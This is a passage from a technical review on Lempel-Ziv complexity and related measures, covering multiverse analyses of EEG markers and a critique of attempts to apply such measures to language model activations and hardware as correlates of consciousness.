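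The interactions clustered in particular pipelines. In one group, the difference between inattentive ADHD and controls depended significantly on alpha frequency in 46 of 48 pipelines. These pipelines computed the ratio from only the aperiodic part of the spectrum and shifted the frequency bands to match each person's alpha rhythm. For someone whose alpha rhythm peaks at 10 Hz, "theta" then meant 4–6 Hz, and for someone with a peak at 8 Hz it meant 2–4 Hz, where aperiodic power is higher. Strzelczyk and colleagues conclude that earlier findings largely reflect aperiodic activity and alpha frequency rather than theta and beta rhythms. Averaging the results of all 576 pipelines would have hidden this pattern.

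Strzelczyk and colleagues used a binomial test to decide which interactions were more common than chance. The test treats the pipelines as independent, which makes its thresholds of about 8 to 10 per cent too lenient. The similar pattern in the second sample is better evidence, but an analysis they added at a reviewer's request showed that differences between the groups were small throughout.

A multiverse analysis of alpha-band markers for depression covered 2,376 pipelines in each of two small public datasets, after the team dropped a filter setting that made no difference. Accuracy in telling patients from healthy people ranged from 35 to 88 per cent in the first dataset and from 19 to 87 per cent in the second. The average in the second was 49 per cent, which is chance level, but a team that happened to choose the best pipeline could have reported 87 per cent.

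Multiverse analysis can miss a flaw that every pipeline shares. In the same analysis, the team inspected the first dataset by eye and found technical artefacts, including a regular 5 Hz wave, in 12 of the 28 healthy people but only one of the 29 patients. Automatic cleaning had not removed them. If every pipeline had relied on automatic cleaning, they might all have agreed on a false difference. A strong, regular wave like this would also lower LZ in the healthy group.

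### Fixing the choices in advance

Researchers can also prevent selective reporting by committing to an analysis before they have data. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan first, and the journal or review body agrees in principle to accept the paper whatever the results. *Detecting differences in conscious contents using EEG complexity measures* is a registered report proposal for LZ and related measures.

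The team planned to record at least 30 people while they saw or heard stimuli that varied in how meaningful they were. Some stimuli would be unrecognisable on most early trials and become recognisable later. Because the stimulus itself stays the same, a change in complexity between the early and later trials could reflect a change in experience. In the proposal, the team committed to using measures of differentiation alone and of differentiation combined with integration, and to sharing the raw data and code. The proposal allows up to 11 months from acceptance to the final manuscript.

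Registration prevents the team from choosing settings because they give a positive result. But a team can still register an unrepresentative pipeline, so registration doesn't show whether other reasonable settings would have given the same answer. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of reasonable analyses instead. Others could later run such a set on the shared recordings.

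### Pipelines that measure different things

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that unjustified pipelines can hide a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show that this can happen with only a few choices. Suppose an analysis has five choices with two options each, and only one option in each pair is justified. Only one of the 32 pipelines (3 per cent) is then fully justified. With three options per choice, it is one in 243 (0.4 per cent). The median of all the results is then weak evidence about the effect of interest, but the size of the analysis makes it look authoritative.

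A team can also make a weak finding look robust by padding the analysis with many near-copies of a pipeline that produces it. Even defensible pipelines may estimate different quantities, and then their average estimates none of those quantities.

Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend justifying each choice by what the analysis is meant to estimate. Options belong in the same multiverse if the analyst has good reason to expect them to measure the same thing about equally well. If one option is clearly better, the analyst should use only that one. If it is unclear whether options are equivalent, the analyst can include them but should treat the results as exploratory.

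By this standard, the 648 LZ pipelines don't form a single multiverse. In clean data, the quantity measured stays roughly the same whether the analyst uses the mean or the median, whichever of the three epoch lengths they choose, and whether they normalise by n/log₂ n or by shuffled copies. It changes with the choice between voltage and amplitude, the sampling rate, the reference, the filter range, and division by phase-randomised surrogates.

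This gives 72 distinct quantities (2 signals × 3 sampling rates × 3 references × 2 filters × 2 kinds of LZ, ordinary and phase-normalised). The 36 quantities that use ordinary LZ have 12 pipelines each, and the 36 that use phase-normalised LZ have six each.

Whether to split the analysis this finely depends on the claim. Twelve pipelines may be enough to test whether the voltage at average-referenced electrodes becomes more predictable under propofol. The claim that "LZ falls under anaesthesia" is much broader, and testing it requires many of the 72 quantities. The results should still be reported separately, because knowing that 60 quantities fell and 12 rose would be more informative than knowing their average.

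Experts will disagree about which pipelines are defensible. For example, someone worried about muscle activity might reject any pipeline that keeps frequencies above 30 Hz. If a team publishes all the results, that reader can look at only the 324 pipelines with the 1–30 Hz filter.

### A multiverse for conscious states

There seems to be no published multiverse analysis of LZ, or of any other entropy measure, across conscious states. The nearest equivalents are checks within single studies. This gap is surprising because the analysis takes little computation. For 20 volunteers in two states, the 648 pipelines would produce only 25,920 average scores, which the label-swapping test could reuse.

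A good study would register the pipelines first, group them by the quantity they estimate, and remove artefacts without knowing which state each recording came from. For each quantity, it would report the direction and size of the difference between states and test them with swapped labels. It would also choose a cut-off using half of the volunteers and test it on the other half, with the same pipeline and with different ones. No multiverse analysis so far has shown how often an LZ cut-off still works when the pipeline changes.

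Several datasets could serve, although none covers everything:

- **Anaesthesia.** The recordings that Breyton and colleagues analysed would allow a comparison between three anaesthetics, if they are available. Ketamine is particularly useful because people often report vivid dreams after it, even though they were unresponsive.
- **Dreaming under sedation.** *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures to capture dreaming during propofol sedation* woke 20 volunteers and asked what they had just experienced. Comparing reports of experience with reports of none, under the same drug, would reduce the problem of muscle tone. But 52 attempts produced 24 reports of an experience and only five of no experience, too few for a precise result.
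- **Sleep.** The public collection that Berger used for permutation entropy is very large. Clinical sleep recordings usually have few EEG channels, however, which may rule out the Laplacian and reduce the 648 pipelines to 432 or fewer.
- **Eyes open and closed.** The Healthy Brain Network, the source of the main ADHD sample, freely shares 128-channel recordings of both conditions. Everyone is awake, so the data can't test LZ as a marker of consciousness, but they would show how large an effect each pipeline finds when people merely open their eyes.

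*The EEGManyPipelines Dataset* includes many versions of the same 33 people's EEG recordings, cleaned by different analyst teams. A researcher could compute LZ on each version with the same options, and the spread would show how much LZ depends on everyday decisions about filtering, referencing and artefacts. The teams prepared these data to study responses to pictures, so some versions may contain only short epochs.

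## Choosing what to measure in an artificial network

All 648 EEG pipelines start from scalp voltages sampled at a known rate. In a language model, software can record every number exactly, without interference from skull or muscle, but there is no convention for which numbers to treat as channels, what counts as a moment in time, or where to set the threshold when computing LZ.

### What a transformer offers

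Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, has 24 layers and keeps 1,024 numbers for each token.

In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a head's attention weights determine how much it takes from each one. Neurons then compute weighted sums of the residual stream and pass each sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. After the last layer, the residual stream determines the probability of every possible next token.

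A researcher could binarize the neuron activations, the residual-stream coordinates, the attention weights or the output probabilities. They could also use sparse features, which a second network learns from the activations, or the physical state of the chip.

### Rotating the coordinates

Layers read the residual stream only through weighted sums, which makes its coordinates partly arbitrary. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, with values 3 and 1, and a neuron reads them with weights 2 and 0. The neuron receives 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6. A 45-degree rotation turns the values into 2.83 and −1.41 and the weights into 1.41 and −1.41, and the neuron still receives 6.

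*ARO* (2026) explains that a model's output stays the same if every matrix that reads or writes the residual stream uses the same rotation. Many models normalise between layers with RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream vector by its root-mean-square value. Rotation doesn't change that value, so RMSNorm doesn't interfere. LayerNorm also subtracts the average over coordinates, but *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to rewrite it as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights.

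In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of the AI company Anthropic tested this by randomly rotating an entire trained model with 200 million parameters. The model's prediction error rose slightly on average, but by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

Engineers also use such rotations. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a translation chip that stores activations as 8-bit integers. A few very large coordinates made the chip round the others too coarsely, so its output was unusable. Rotating the residual stream spread the large values over all coordinates and restored the correct translation.

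Rotation can change LZ substantially. Suppose one coordinate carries the large periodic source from the electrode example and the other carries the small random source. Their LZ values are about 0.02 and 1, which average 0.51. After a 45-degree rotation, the periodic source determines every symbol in both coordinates, and the average falls to 0.02.

Rotation can also create a difference between two conditions. If the periodic source shrinks to a quarter of its size in the second condition, the average in the original coordinates stays at 0.51 because neither source's pattern has changed. In the rotated coordinates, the random source now determines every symbol, and the average rises from 0.02 to 1.

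### When coordinates are special

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, say that activations have a privileged basis when the architecture or training makes some coordinate axes special. Neuron activations have one because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the inputs to ReLU would change the output.

Even neurons are not completely fixed units, because one ReLU neuron can be split into two that share its input, as Theus and colleagues note. For example, ReLU(4) = ReLU(1) + ReLU(3). Suppose two neurons have LZ values of 0.2 and 0.8, an average of 0.5. Splitting the second into three copies raises the average to 0.65 without changing the network's output. Multichannel LZ would tend to fall after the same split, as it did when Schartner and colleagues duplicated channels.

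The axes inside an attention head are even more arbitrary than those of the residual stream. A head compares a query vector for one token with key vectors for others, and these vectors affect the output only through their dot products. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the key weights can therefore compensate for any invertible mixing of the query weights. Many models encode token positions in a way that restricts this freedom without removing it.

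| Observable | Changes that leave the model's output the same but can alter single-channel LZ |
|---|---|
| Neuron activations (ReLU) | splitting a neuron into copies |
| Residual-stream coordinates | any rotation |
| Queries and keys | most invertible mixings |
| Attention weights | splitting a head into copies |
| Sparse features | learning the features again from a new random start |
| Output probabilities | none |

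Training can also make the residual-stream coordinates special, although the architecture gives no reason for it. In a typical layer of their model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common, was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

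Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm and largely ruled out rounding errors, which left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the main suspected cause of the effect. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's own past gradients, so the path training takes depends on the choice of axes. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappeared in a small model trained with plain gradient descent. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside their attention heads. Under Adam, the copies diverged from the first step, and their combined query-key weights ended up 56 per cent apart.

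The coordinates of an Adam-trained model are therefore not random mixtures, which is some reason to look at them. But the alignment is a result of how the model was trained, and a model can work equally well without it. Anthropic's models learned equally well when fixed random rotations separated the layers from the residual stream, and anyone can rotate a finished model without changing its outputs.

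Some coordinates also take values several orders of magnitude above the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls these massive activations and finds them only in intermediate layers. They mostly occur at the first token or other tokens with little meaning, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 256 tokens and stays between −1 and 1 afterwards. Its mean is about 3.9, so thresholding at the mean gives the string 1000..., which splits into three words (1 · 0 · 00...) whatever the other 255 values are. A random rotation over 1,024 coordinates would reduce the spike to about 31 in each, moving their means by only about 0.12. Dropping the affected tokens or thresholding at the median avoids the problem.

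### Superposition and sparse features

A network can represent more features than it has coordinates if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap, which is called superposition. One coordinate then carries a weighted sum of many features, much as an electrode records a weighted sum of many brain sources.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks designed to undo the mixing. They learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. If the model's activations are rotated, the dictionary can be rotated with them, which leaves the feature values and the LZ computed on them unchanged.

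However, it may not survive retraining the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different random seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model. Only 30 per cent of about 131,000 features were shared. Dictionary size also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that features from large dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones.

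These results may overstate the problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Restricting LZ to those features would be a sensible precaution.

Sparsity also limits the score. A feature that is active on 1 per cent of tokens has an entropy of at most 0.08 bits per token, however irregular its timing. The researcher's choice of how sparse to make the features therefore largely determines the average LZ.

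### Tokens, layers or clock cycles

EEG has a sampling rate in hertz, so researchers can convert one recording to the rate of another. The most obvious time step in a language model is the token, which has no fixed duration. A faster chip produces more tokens per second with the same activations. A model can also process a whole prompt at once, with the same result as processing it token by token, so token order reflects position in the text rather than time.

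Tokens also vary in how much text they cover. One model may represent a long word as a single token, while another splits it into three. A feature that stays active for the whole word is then recorded as 1 in the first model and 111 in the second. Switching between the models is like changing the sampling rate by an amount that varies from word to word.

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) took one sample per token from GPT-2-medium and filtered the result to 0.05–0.15 cycles per token. They acknowledge that this range has no direct equivalent in hertz and recommend repeating the analysis with other ranges.

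Treating layers as time steps gives very short strings. With 24 layers, the divisor n/log₂ n is 5.2, so even the alternating string scores 0.57. Each layer also adds to what is already in the residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, which lowers LZ regardless of the text.

At the chip level, the natural time step is the clock cycle. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe a simulated computer that needs eight updates to calculate one step of the system it imitates. If that system produced coin tosses, a register holding the result would repeat each symbol eight times. The register's entropy rate would be 1 bit per simulated step, or 0.125 bits per update.

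### Where to put the threshold

For a ReLU neuron, zero is a natural threshold because it separates active from inactive. Using the mean as the threshold can give a different string. If a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 4, 1, 0, 0, 3, 0, a threshold of zero gives 00110010, while the mean, which is 1, gives 00100010.

The median is a poor threshold for neurons that are usually inactive. Here it is 0, so the result depends on the rule for ties. If only values above the median become 1, the string is the same as with the zero threshold. If values equal to the median also become 1, as in the multiscale EEG method of Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues, the string is 11111111.

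The mean or median is a more reasonable threshold than zero for binarizing a residual-stream coordinate, because the coordinate can have a constant offset. Sparse features often have their own rule for when they are active. In a TopK autoencoder, only the k strongest features stay active at each token, so whether a feature becomes 1 depends partly on how strong the other features are.

### Software or chip

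All the observables so far except the chip belong to the computation. Most functionalists would measure the computation, because they hold that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. They would expect the same model to have the same mental properties on any chip that runs it correctly.

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would measure the hardware. According to IIT, consciousness is identical to a physical system's cause-effect structure, meaning how its parts constrain one another, and Φ measures the amount of this structure. Marshall and colleagues compared a small system of four units with a 117-unit computer that simulated it perfectly. The four units formed a single whole with a high Φ for its size. The computer split into 24 small parts, each with a low Φ, and did the same when simulating a different system.

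In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain why something similar applies to language models running on ordinary processors. Every token can depend on all the tokens before it in the software, but the transistors that compute one attention head don't constrain those that compute another. The hardware moves data between memory and generic circuits on a fixed schedule.

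Computing LZ on the chip's activity would not satisfy IIT either. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites three systems with the same function and overall dynamics but different causal structures and values of Φ. If their recorded states are the same, so is their LZ. Φ depends on what each unit would do in other circumstances, which a recording of spontaneous activity doesn't contain.

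LZ measured on a chip also depends on details that no theory of consciousness mentions. For example, some processors encrypt the contents of memory, so the stored bits look almost random and have nearly the maximum LZ, whatever the program is doing.

Researchers sometimes apply ideas from IIT to software anyway. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) computes an IIT-based measure for each output token, although output tokens are the wrong thing to measure under IIT. The paper calls this a measure of token-level consciousness but denies that a high value shows the model to be conscious.

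### The argument from invariance

The effect of rotation supports a general argument against computing LZ from residual-stream coordinates:

1. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights leaves the model's function unchanged.
2. The rotation can change the LZ of the thresholded coordinates.
3. A property of the function must be the same in any two models that compute the same function.

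This LZ is therefore not a property of the function. If consciousness depends only on the function, two models can be equally conscious and still have different scores. Yao and colleagues make the same argument for any quantity computed from internal representations.

The first premise is secure, given the mathematics and Anthropic's test. We know only that the second can be true. In a real model, averaging over a thousand coordinates might make the change small, so researchers would have to measure it.

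The third premise depends on what "function" means. If it means only the relation between inputs and outputs, a giant lookup table that gives the same answers as a person has the same function as the person. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) consider this definition too coarse. They want a functionalist account to include internal mechanisms and how those mechanisms respond to interventions.

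This refinement does little to defend LZ. Rotating a network's activations changes the network much less than replacing it with a table does. Every direction in the original model has a counterpart in the rotated one, and pushing the activations along either has the same effect on all later layers and on the output. The two models differ internally only if individual coordinates count as mechanisms, and there is little reason to think they do in the residual stream.

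Rotating a model can change its LZ value without changing its function or the relevant hardware. Only the numbers in memory change, while the chip has the same circuits and runs the same operations on the same schedule. Supporters of IIT believe that consciousness depends on implementation, so two models with the same function could differ in consciousness, and a measure that differs between them might reflect a real difference. But a model and its rotated copy would probably have very similar values under IIT, because in Marshall and colleagues' example the computer's causal structure stayed much the same even when the program changed completely.

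Someone could also object that a trained model has particular coordinates, and their Lempel-Ziv complexity is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers must show the result is stable across random seeds and training runs before claiming anything more general.

Changing the EEG montage alters LZ without changing the brain, yet LZ still helps to distinguish waking from anaesthesia. A marker doesn't have to be invariant if researchers keep the set-up fixed and check the marker against known cases. Researchers can likewise compare two conditions in one model if they keep the coordinates fixed. But such a comparison can only show that a score tracks consciousness if someone already knows in which condition the model is conscious.

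### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to test how much rotation changes the LZ value. Multiplying recorded activations by a random rotation gives exactly the values a rotated model would produce, so the model doesn't need to be changed. Repeating this with a hundred random rotations would give a range of LZ values to report next to the original. The test requires every coordinate of a layer, but Ugail and Howard recorded only a random 32 of 1,024 in each of four layers, so it can't be run on their recordings.

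Another option is a measure that rotation cannot change. One that Yao and colleagues list is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance:

participation ratio = (sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances),

where the variances are those of the principal components. The two sources in the rotation example have variances of 4 and 1, so the ratio is 25/17, or 1.47, in any rotated version. But the participation ratio ignores order, and shuffling the tokens would leave it unchanged, so it can't replace LZ.

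LZ computed on the principal components would preserve token order. If the model's coordinates are rotated, the components rotate with them, so their values stay the same except for a possible change of sign, which only swaps the 0s and 1s. But a component's variance may be a poor measure of its importance, and a massive activation could dominate the first component. A multichannel version of CSER would also be unaffected by rotation, but modelling how 1,024 coordinates depend on their previous values takes over a million weights, and a text of 256 tokens supplies only about 262,000 numbers to fit them.

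Researchers can also choose units by their causal effects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic team found, for each token in the vocabulary, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. If the model's activation space is rotated, these directions rotate with it, so LZ computed on activity along them would not depend on the choice of axes. Each direction is also tied to a particular token, which gives it a meaning that single coordinates lack.

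The method still involves choices. An activation vector has no unique description in terms of the directions, because there are more directions than coordinates. The team limits how many directions can be active at once, and calls this limit "somewhat arbitrary". The readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Apart from some extensions, the method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

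A theory of consciousness could settle more of these choices. The Anthropic team drew on global workspace theory, in which content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Under this theory, the relevant units are those that carry the broadcast. In IIT, the right units and time step are those that maximise integrated information. This is the most principled rule available, but it is infeasible to calculate for large systems, and Marshall and colleagues warn that no one has systematically validated the usual shortcuts.

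Relying on a theory also shifts the disagreement to which theory to use. Chandaria and colleagues combined several theories in a model of how likely current language models are to have the capacity for consciousness. The probability ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the weight given to each theory and the interpretation of the evidence. They present these figures to show how much the result depends on the assumptions, not as an estimate.

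Researchers who don't want to commit to a theory can report results for every choice, as in a multiverse analysis. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's standard, neurons, residual-stream coordinates and sparse features are different quantities and need separate results. Random rotations of one layer can be grouped in the same analysis because they describe the same activations equally well. For the residual stream, the rotation test and LZ on principal components seem the best starting point. Directions chosen for their causal effects are more promising if the question concerns particular content.

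### Why brain results give no calibration

Even if a measure stayed the same under every rotation, researchers would not know which of its values indicate consciousness. They could set a cut-off for PCI because they could test it on people who confirmed whether they had been conscious, but no comparable group of networks exists.

A language model's own reports can't show whether it has experiences, because it learned from text in which people describe theirs. Chandaria and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and the model correctly identified it. These results are better evidence of access to internal states than ordinary self-description, but they leave open whether the models experience anything.

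Networks also have no accepted equivalent of anaesthesia. Researchers can remove attention heads or add noise to the weights, but they don't know whether either would reduce consciousness. Without such a reference state, a high score is uninformative, because random activations would score highest.

Borrowing a value from EEG does not solve this. One part of Ugail and Howard's index measures how strongly fluctuations persist over time and gives the best score to an exponent of 0.7, a value typical of waking EEG. They call this a heuristic, adopted "in the absence of a principled transformer-specific calibration". The EEG exponent describes voltages that sum the activity of many neurons over seconds or minutes, while the transformer exponent describes single coordinates over windows of 4 to 32 tokens. LZ cut-offs are already unreliable between EEG laboratories that use different filters, and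 EEG and transformer recordings also differ in the signal, the units and the meaning of time.

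## Complexity-style measures applied to language models

No published study seems to have computed LZ on the activations of a current language model, but several teams have tried something close. Ugail and Howard computed an index of persistence and synchrony from the activations of GPT-2-medium. Salvi and Wolfson computed LZ on the power management of a processor running two Llama models (*Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, 2026). Li estimated Φ from activations reduced to four binary units (*Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, 2025). In all three studies, the conditions also differed in the text the model processed, so a difference in the score may come from the text rather than the model.

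### Persistence and synchrony in GPT-2

Ugail and Howard ran 15 trials in each of five conditions, and GPT-2-medium generated 256 tokens in each trial. In three conditions, the intact model answered reasoning prompts, repeated a word or phrase, or answered the reasoning prompts at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. In the other two, the model answered the reasoning prompts after they had damaged its top four layers (20 to 23, counting from 0). They either removed 12 of the 16 attention heads in each of these layers or added noise to their weights.

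The index has two parts, both computed from 128 residual-stream coordinates in layers 1, 4, 7 and 10. The first part uses the Hurst exponent, H, which is about 0.5 for white noise and higher when fluctuations persist from token to token. To estimate H, the team computed a running total of each coordinate's values over time and split it into windows of 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. They then subtracted a straight-line fit from each window and measured how fast the remaining fluctuations grew with window length.

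For the second part, Ugail and Howard filtered each coordinate to keep only slow waves and found its phase at every token. If each phase is an arrow of length 1, the length of the average arrow, R, is 1 when all phases agree and close to 0 when they are scattered. They used the standard deviation of R over time, which they call metastability. They scored H by its closeness to 0.7, expressed both parts in standard deviations across all 75 trials, and averaged them.

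| Condition | H | Metastability | Index, all four layers | Index, layers 1 and 4 | Index, layers 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 | 0.196 | 0.417 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 | −0.787 | −0.503 |
| High temperature | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 | −0.048 | −0.247 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.444 | 0.115 |
| Noisy weights | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.219 |

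Only one of the four comparisons with the reasoning condition, the one with high temperature, stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. In layers 1 and 4, the model with missing heads scored more than twice as high as the intact one. Ugail and Howard describe the ordering as stable across layers, with reasoning highest and repetition lowest, but later acknowledge this exception.

The statistics are also inconsistent. Repetition has by far the lowest index, yet its difference from reasoning was not significant after correction. The paper gives standard errors of 0.077 for reasoning and 0.098 for repetition, which imply a t-value of about 7.9, but it reports 2.48, so either the standard errors or the test must be wrong.

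The metastability values are close to what chance would produce. If N channels have unrelated phases, R still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.46/√N. For 128 channels that is 0.041, and all five conditions fall between 0.039 and 0.041. Metastability, the second half of the index, therefore gives no evidence that the coordinates' phases were related. Converting the values to standard deviations hides this, because it can turn a difference of 0.001 into a large score. For persistence, all five conditions have a higher H than white noise, which would score just under 0.6 with windows this short.

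Another problem is that the team recorded only from layers below the damaged ones. Information in a transformer passes upwards, so damage to layers 20 to 23 can't change what layers 1 to 10 compute from a given text. It can only change which tokens the model writes, which the lower layers then process. Those layers had the same weights in every condition, so every difference in the table comes from the prompt or the generated text. Ugail and Howard make this point about the damaged models, and suggest recording from the damaged layers and matching the unpredictability of the output.

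They report results for only one frequency band, tested only one model, and didn't vary the target of 0.7 or the equal weighting of the two parts. The ordering stayed mostly the same across random subsets of the 128 coordinates, but they didn't test the other 992 coordinates in each layer, which could give a different ordering. They state that the index does not measure consciousness or subjective experience.

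### LZ of a processor's power throttling

Salvi and Wolfson looked for a hardware signal that the model can't control but that changes with emotional content. They call such signals machine correlates of consciousness, by analogy with a person's EEG. They chose throttling, in which a processor slows its cores because it is too hot or has exceeded its power budget. They ran Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 70B on a server processor and recorded how many clock cycles of throttling occurred across all cores in each millisecond.

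The models read 20 emotional prompts, such as a car crash or an industrial accident told in the second person, and 20 neutral ones, such as filing a tax return. Each model generated exactly 50 tokens after each prompt. A run consisted of all 20 prompts of one kind, a full reboot, and then all 20 of the other kind, with the model restarted between trials. Eight runs gave 320 trials per model. To compute LZ, the team binarized each trial's trace at its median, applied the 1976 parsing rule and divided the count by n/log₂ n.

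The 7B model showed no significant differences. For the 70B model, the team also ran 20 longer sessions in which the model read all the prompts of one kind without a restart.

| Feature, 70B model | Single trials: higher for | Corrected p | Runs that agree | Whole sessions: higher for | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ | emotional | 0.001 | 6 of 8 | emotional | 1.0 |
| Spectral entropy | emotional | < 0.001 | 7 of 8 | emotional | 0.43 |
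| Slope over time | neutral | < 0.001 | 7 of 8 | neutral | 1.0 |
| Variance | neutral | < 0.001 | 8 of 8 | emotional | 1.0 |
| Average throttling | not tested | | | emotional | 0.018 |

The LZ difference in single trials was small. A randomly chosen emotional trial had higher LZ than a randomly chosen neutral one about 62 per cent of the time. The p-value of 0.001 was calculated as if the 320 trials were independent, but each group of 20 shared one boot of the machine, so any difference between a run's two boots would affect all 40 of its trials. LZ differed in the same direction in six of the eight runs, and at least that much agreement would occur by chance 29 per cent of the time. Variance differed in the same direction in all eight runs, which would occur by chance 0.8 per cent of the time, but the difference was in the opposite direction in the whole sessions.

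The null result for LZ over whole sessions is weak evidence against an effect, because 20 sessions are too few to detect a difference of the size observed. That difference was 0.36 standard deviations, close to the roughly 0.4 found in single trials. The slope is more of a concern, because its difference almost disappeared over whole sessions. The only significant difference over whole sessions was in average throttling, which was 5 per cent higher for emotional prompts, and only one of the team's two tests found it significant.

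LZ and slope may also measure the same thing. Salvi and Wolfson interpret the slopes as a stronger drift in neutral trials, and a steady drift lowers LZ when the threshold is a single median. Subtracting the trend before binarizing would show whether any LZ difference remains. Salvi and Wolfson didn't try this, and they report no other threshold, sampling interval or divisor.

The paper lists several differences between the prompt sets besides emotion. The share of distinct words was 0.672 in the emotional prompts and 0.604 in the neutral ones, and the sets also differed in syntax and narrative style. The prompts were matched for length using the Llama 2 tokenizer, but Llama 3.1 splits text differently, so the length match is uncertain for Llama 3.1, the only model that showed an effect.

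It is also hard to see how emotional content would affect the throttling signal. In both models every token passes through all the weights, so two prompts with the same number of tokens require almost the same operations and memory reads. Power use can still vary slightly because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits change, but any difference in wording could cause that. Salvi and Wolfson propose two useful tests, one with neutral prompts that match the emotional ones in predictability and syntax, and one with emotional prompts that begin with an instruction to copy the passage word for word.

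### Thousands of dimensions reduced to four bits

Li used answers that people had given in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend. Human raters had already scored the answers. Li fed them to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and asked whether better answers produced a higher Φ. Computing Φ takes rapidly more time as units are added, so Li reduced the activations in several steps:

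1. Replace each answer token's vector with a weighted average of the question's vectors, giving more weight to similar ones.
2. Join answers with the same score into a series of between 50 and about 1,000 tokens, adding paraphrases by other AI models where there were too few answers.
3. Reduce the 4,096 or 8,192 coordinates to the first four principal components.
4. Binarize each component at its own mean, which leaves 16 possible states per token.
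5. Count how often each state follows each other state, and compute Φ from the resulting probabilities.

Li repeated the second to fourth steps with different lengths and random selections of answers, and kept the series that best met the statistical assumptions behind Φ. Li derived the components separately for each series, so the first unit for good answers may represent a different direction from the first unit for poor ones.

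A result had to meet three criteria. Good answers had to have a higher average Φ than poor ones on more than 80 per cent of a task's questions. The overall difference had to be significant. Φ also had to predict the scores better than a simple description of the same four components, made from the first and last vectors of a stretch of text, their product and their difference.

No result met all three criteria, and none in the last layer met the first. Across 13 layers per model, four results met the first two criteria but failed the third, all of them in layers 24 to 29 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Li notes that deeper layers carry more of a sentence's meaning, but four results are roughly what chance would produce. Four models, 13 layers, four tasks and two versions of Φ allow up to 416 comparisons, and for a task with 13 questions, coin tosses would meet the first criterion about 1 per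 cent of the time. The second criterion is easier to meet than it seems, because it counts repeated versions of the same series as separate samples.

Two results, both from the last layer of Mixtral 8x7B, did meet all three criteria when Li shuffled the order of the coordinates. Li calls this a "potentially profound, yet tentative" indication of consciousness, but it seems likely to be an artifact of the method. Shuffling the coordinates the same way for every token is a kind of rotation, and principal components rotate with the data, so Φ should not change. If it did change, either the shuffling differed within a series, which scrambles the signal, or the result depends on the random search for a suitable series.

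Short series are another source of error. A series of 500 tokens contains 499 transitions, about two for each of the 256 possible pairs of states. With so few transitions, independent units will appear to influence one another by chance, and Φ will be above zero. This error depends on the series' length, which varied. Li could measure it by replacing the four units with coin tosses and keeping the lengths the same. Li didn't try more than four components or a threshold other than the mean, and discussed alternatives to the first step without running them.

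Li concludes that these representations show no statistically significant signs of consciousness. The study is better evidence about this reduction than about the models, because the discarded components might behave differently.

### What three controls would show

None of the three studies tested random text or an untrained model, and only Li tried anything like a rotation. All three controls take little compute compared with the original experiments.

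| Study | Same tokens in random order | Untrained copy of the model | Rotated residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugail and Howard | a score as high as for reasoning would mean that the index doesn't track reasoning | differences that remain come from the text | shows whether the original coordinates are unusual |
| Salvi and Wolfson | a difference that remains comes from vocabulary, not from the story | a difference that remains doesn't depend on anything the model learned | a difference that changes depends on how the chip stores the numbers |
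| Li | differences in Φ that remain don't reflect the meaning of the answers | differences that remain come from the text or the reduction | should change nothing |

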